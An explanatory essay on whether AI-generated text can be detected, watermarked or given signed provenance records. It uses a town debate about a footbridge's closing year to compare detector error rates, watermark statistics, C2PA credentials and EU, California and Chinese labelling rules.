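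A marker string is a fixed, otherwise meaningless sequence of characters that people put in a document to ask developers not to train on it. People who write tests for AI models use such strings to keep the questions out of training data. A developer can find every marked document with a simple search, without judging the wording. But developers can ignore the request, and someone who copies one paragraph from a marked page will probably leave the string behind. Marker strings also work badly on forums, because a marker on one AI comment could lead a developer to exclude the whole page, including the human replies that correct the comment.

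Records of who checked a text would be more useful, because they would let a developer select for accuracy instead of origin. *Anti-AI in the Wild* likewise concludes that developers can't rely on filters that judge surface quality, and need to check either the content or where it came from. If the resident records that she compared the date with two newspaper reports, a developer can test a sample of such records and decide whether to trust the site. False records would be easy to write, so the testing matters, though it would take far more work than searching for a string.

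Gwern's rule, which exempts samples, requires people who post AI text to make sure it is worth reading and worth training on. They must check that the references exist and support what the text says, fix any errors, and confirm that a model's edits are improvements. Gwern argues that an unimproved answer adds nothing, since any reader could get one from a chatbot, and that posting it "pollutes the commons".

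The rule fits the research on synthetic data better than a ban does, because it requires the selection and checking that make such data useful. However, it leaves no marker that a developer could use to find the checked text. A paragraph that someone spent an hour correcting may look much like one pasted in unread, and Wiki Education's review showed how often AI text with real references fails a check. Also recording the checks would solve part of this problem.

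One forum comment hardly affects a model trained on trillions of tokens if thousands of other pages cover the same subject, but it can matter a good deal more if few others do. The town's debate may be one of only three or four pages on the web that say when the footbridge closed. If someone there gives the year as 1987 without checking it, that claim could make up a large share of what the next model learns about the closure.

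## Whether machine origin can be recorded or detected

Suppose the resident pasted the chatbot's paragraph about the footbridge into the town's debate without mentioning the chatbot. A neighbour could run it through an AI-text detector. The chatbot's developer may be able to check it for a watermark, a statistical pattern its system put into the text. If the paragraph came from a file, the file may carry a signed record of its origin.

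### What detectors measure

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is by running it through a language model and averaging the log-probabilities of its words. AI text tends to use words that language models rate as probable, so a high average points to AI. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes this method alongside commercial detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram, which are neural networks trained on human and AI text. Pangram, which the EA Forum uses for its labels, is trained partly on human texts and closely matched AI-written counterparts, so it has to learn from the remaining differences, which are mostly in style.

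Human writing can be predictable too, so detectors based on predictability can mistake it for AI output. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of these essays as AI-written, but flagged few essays by American schoolchildren. People writing in a second language often use a narrower range of words, which makes their writing more predictable.

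The 61% figure doesn't apply to today's Pangram or GPTZero, which work differently. But a detector with a low average error rate can still have a high one for a particular group. If 5% of a forum's members write in a second language, and a detector wrongly flags 10% of their posts and 0.5% of everyone else's, its overall false-alarm rate is only about 1%.

### How current detectors perform

The best detectors do very well on text that is entirely human or entirely AI. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts, including Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles, and on samples from three recent models. Neither detector made a mistake. No errors in 200 human texts is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 1.5%, by the calculation used earlier for aircraft flights.

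*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and ranked Pangram first, with an overall score of 0.982 out of 1, and GPTZero second, with 0.909. A third commercial product, Originality.ai, caught AI text well but wrongly flagged more human text.

The leading detectors still disagree fairly often. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares two of them on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had classified as AI and half as human. GPTZero classified 118 differently, including 108 that Pangram had classified as AI and GPTZero classified as human. Nobody had established whether people or AI wrote the articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was right.

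Detectors have the most trouble with text that a person wrote and a model edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested abstracts of research papers from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots could have written them. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals. After a model lightly edited the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%.

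Whether those flags are errors depends on the rule being enforced. Under a ban on all AI wording, they would be correct. An author who polishes her language with AI, as her journal allows, has done nothing wrong, but her paper may get the same flag as one that a model wrote. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* reaches the conclusion in its title for this reason. Detectors also miss deliberately disguised text. In the test on abstracts, they caught fewer than 4% of AI rewrites that had been processed again to look human.

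Some detectors offer a "mixed" verdict for partly AI-written text, but it is less reliable than an "AI" verdict. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled human essays "AI". GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted its less confident ones. Applicants usually submit several essays, which raises the chance that at least one is wrongly flagged. With a 1% false-alarm rate and independent errors, that chance is 4.9% for someone who writes five essays unaided.

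### How often a flag is right

A detector's error rates don't directly give the chance that a flagged text is AI-written. That also depends on how common AI text is.

If a detector catches 98% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, the share of its flags that are correct depends on how common AI texts are. In a set of 10,000 posts, a tenth of them AI-written, it would flag 980 of the 1,000 AI posts and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so about 92% of the flagged posts would be AI-written. If only one post in a hundred were AI-written, it would flag 98 of the 100 AI posts and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so about half of the flagged posts would be human-written.

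Catching every AI post would barely help in the second case, because the 99 false alarms would remain. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of flags that are correct from about 50% to 91%. But a few hundred human texts are too few to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. A tester would need to run the detector on about 3,000 human texts with no false alarms to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.1%.

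Wiki Education's detector flagged 178 of 3,078 Wikipedia articles. At the error rates in this example, people would have written about 29 of the 178. That many mistakes would be acceptable for choosing which articles to check, which is how Wiki Education used the flags, but not for punishing the writers.

### How a watermark works

A watermark is a pattern that the developer chooses to put in a model's text, whereas detectors look for patterns that models happen to produce. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published one of the best-known watermarking methods in 2023. Before the model picks each word, the method uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into favoured words and the rest, then makes the model slightly more likely to pick a favoured one. The division changes from word to word, so a reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count the favoured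 words in the finished text.

If *T* is the number of words, *g* the number of favoured ones and γ the share of the vocabulary that is favoured at each step, the test is

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of favoured words beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the usual size of random variation. Real systems count tokens, which may be parts of words. Suppose half the vocabulary is favoured at each step, and 130 of a text's 200 words are favoured. Chance would give about 100, so *z* = 30/√50, or about 4.2. About one in 75,000 texts without the watermark would score this high.

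Short texts give much weaker evidence. If 13 words out of 20 are favoured, the share is the same 65%, but *z* is only 1.3, and a result at least that high occurs by chance about 13% of the time. In a five-word sentence such as "The bridge closed in 1987", all the words would be favoured by chance one time in 32.

SynthID, a method from Google DeepMind, watermarks text by changing how a model chooses between suitable words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the version that Anthropic uses. A model often has several suitable next words, such as "overcast" and "grey", and uses a random number to choose between them. SynthID derives that number from the key and the last few words, so it has no fixed preference for one set of words. The choices look as random as before, but someone with the key can test whether the word choices match the key. Google compared users'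 ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers from its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference.

This kind of watermarking works only where the model could have chosen different words. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, after which only "Mathematica" is correct. Likewise, a chatbot that has found the footbridge's closing year in a newspaper report has no equally good alternative to that year, so the date will carry little or none of the watermark, though the words around it can.

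Rewriting a watermarked text weakens the signal, because new words match the key only by chance. *ByteMark* (2026) tested light damage by deleting about 15% of the words at random or inserting 15% more tokens. Several methods, including SynthID and the favoured-word test, still separated watermarked from human text well. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), however, rephrasing whole texts nearly always removed a signal that the test had found. The SynthID set-up in that study was inconclusive for 80% of texts even before rewriting, but it was a research version, so Google's own system may do better.

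### Who adds watermarks and who can check them

Google puts SynthID watermarks into most of its AI-generated text, according to Information Age. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for models from Claude Opus 3 to the current Claude Fable 5.2, and they apply worldwide. OpenAI announced its system, textGrain, in October 2026. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that textGrain covers eligible output in the European Union, and that business customers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface can switch it on anywhere.

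OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) notes that editing can weaken the watermark, according to the company's own tests.

The neighbour probably can't check the resident's comment for any of these watermarks. Anthropic offers its text detector to approved organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and news media, and OpenAI is offering its own to researchers first. Google opened a detector to everyone on 7 October, but Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, describes it as a tool for images, video and audio, not text. One argument for restricting access is that people could use a public detector to edit a text until the mark disappeared, but the restriction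 leaves most readers dependent on someone else to check for them.

A watermark check covers only one developer's key, so text without Claude's watermark may have come from ChatGPT or from a model that someone runs on their own computer without a watermark.

A positive result can mislead in the other direction. If the resident writes her memories of the bridge in Polish and asks Claude to translate them, the translation carries a watermark because Claude chose every English word, although the memories are hers. Anthropic therefore describes a detected watermark as a sign that Claude may have written or processed the text, not as proof of who wrote it.

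### Signed records

A content credential is a signed record attached to a file, following a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The program that makes the file records details such as the tool and the date, computes a short fingerprint of the content, and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Other software can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the content has changed since, because changing even one letter would change the fingerprint.

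An intact credential is therefore stronger evidence of origin than a detector's score. It can carry far more information than a watermark but is much easier to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, changes of file format and screenshots among the causes of loss. OpenAI adds a SynthID watermark to its images partly so that some signal remains if the credential is lost.

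Plain text has no separate place to store a record of its origin. C2PA's implementation guidance lists text among the formats that don't support embedding and suggests storing the record elsewhere. If a resident copies a paragraph from a signed document into a town debate, the record isn't copied with it.

C2PA has since added a way around this, described in a discussion paper for the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard set of characters for computers. Unicode has 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can use them to write the whole record into the text itself. The record can then survive copying and pasting.

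Storing a signed record in text as invisible characters is awkward for a forum comment. A record of 3,000 bytes would add about 3,000 invisible characters to "The bridge closed in 1987", and a website that removes unusual characters would delete it. If someone copied one paragraph of a longer text or corrected a spelling mistake, the words would no longer match the signature. Retyping the sentence would lose the record. Anthropic attaches credentials to supported files, such as images, and relies on watermarks for text in a chat.

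A valid signature also doesn't make a claim true, so a signed newspaper article can still give the wrong year for the bridge.

### What the law requires for text

The European Union places the broadest duty on AI developers. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes an exception for systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user put in. The European Commission gives spelling and grammar correction as examples.

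The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems launched from that date. An amendment gave older systems until 2 December, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explained. That extension has now expired, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Companies that don't comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary way to show compliance and adds no duties. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, have signed it. It has an exception for very short texts. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, put the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Most comments in the footbridge debate would be shorter than that.

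Article 50(4) requires a visible disclosure when an organisation publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest. The requirement doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper could therefore publish an AI-drafted history of the bridge without a label once an editor had reviewed it, and readers would have to trust that the editor had checked the year. The resident's comment doesn't need a label because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use.

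California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, sets no requirements for text. It applies to generative AI services with more than a million monthly users or visitors, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). Providers must put hidden disclosures into images, video and audio, give users the option of a visible disclosure, and offer a free detection tool. An earlier version of the bill (LegiScan, *Bill Text*) would have required the detection tool to cover text too. LexBlog explains that legislators removed "text" from the duties but left it in the definition of a generative AI system. A company that offers only a text chatbot can therefore meet the definition but have no content that it must mark. TechInformed reported that legislators were already considering further changes when the Act took effect.

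China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, cover AI-generated text and define both visible and hidden labels (translation by the law firm Sidley, 2025). Chatbot providers must put a visible notice in an appropriate place when the chatbot's text could mislead or confuse the public (Inside Privacy). A national standard specifies what the visible labels look like and which metadata the hidden ones contain. People who publish AI-generated content online must also declare it and use the platform's labelling tool (Loeb & Loeb, 2025).

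The resident would therefore have to declare the AI paragraph she pasted on a Chinese platform, but not under the EU or California rules. Of the three, the Chinese duty is closest to what LessWrong asks of its members, and it has the same weakness, because if she deletes the notice and declares nothing, no one can enforce the rule until someone spots the omission.

### When someone restates the claim

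The three methods work on different versions of the resident's comment:

| What she posts | Detector | Watermark | Signed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's 300-word answer, unchanged | Will probably flag it | The developer can probably find one, if the model adds it | Lost, unless invisible characters carry it |
| Her own 300 words, after a chatbot corrected the grammar | May flag it | Probably too few new words | Lost, unless invisible characters carry it |
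| One sentence of the chatbot's answer | Has too little text | Has too little text | No longer matches the signature |
| The date, in her own words | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Has none |

Better technology can improve the results in the first three rows but not the last, because all three methods trace wording or files. The reporter who took the year from the history website wrote his own sentence, so the newspaper could truthfully sign the article as human work.

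A record of the claim's sources would deal with this case, because it would track the date rather than the wording around it. Each person who repeated the year would note where they got it and whether they had checked it. The resident could then trace 1987 from Wikipedia back to the chatbot's unchecked answer. If the website's owner corrected the year, she would also know which pages had relied on him.

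People would have to write these records, and some would forget or lie. A reader could still check an entry that names a newspaper report by reading the report, but has no comparable way to check a statement that nobody used AI. C2PA's format could hold part of such a record, since it can list the files that went into a new file. The newspaper's signature would show only that the newspaper had listed the report, so a reader would still need to open the report.

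The record wouldn't replace labels on wording where readers want to know whose thoughts they are reading, as in an opinion piece or an account of someone's feelings. For the footbridge, the record could be as short as "Closed to pedestrians in 1989, according to the local newspaper's report that year, which I have read." If that entry is accurate, the council can make its decision without knowing whether a chatbot wrote the sentence containing the date.
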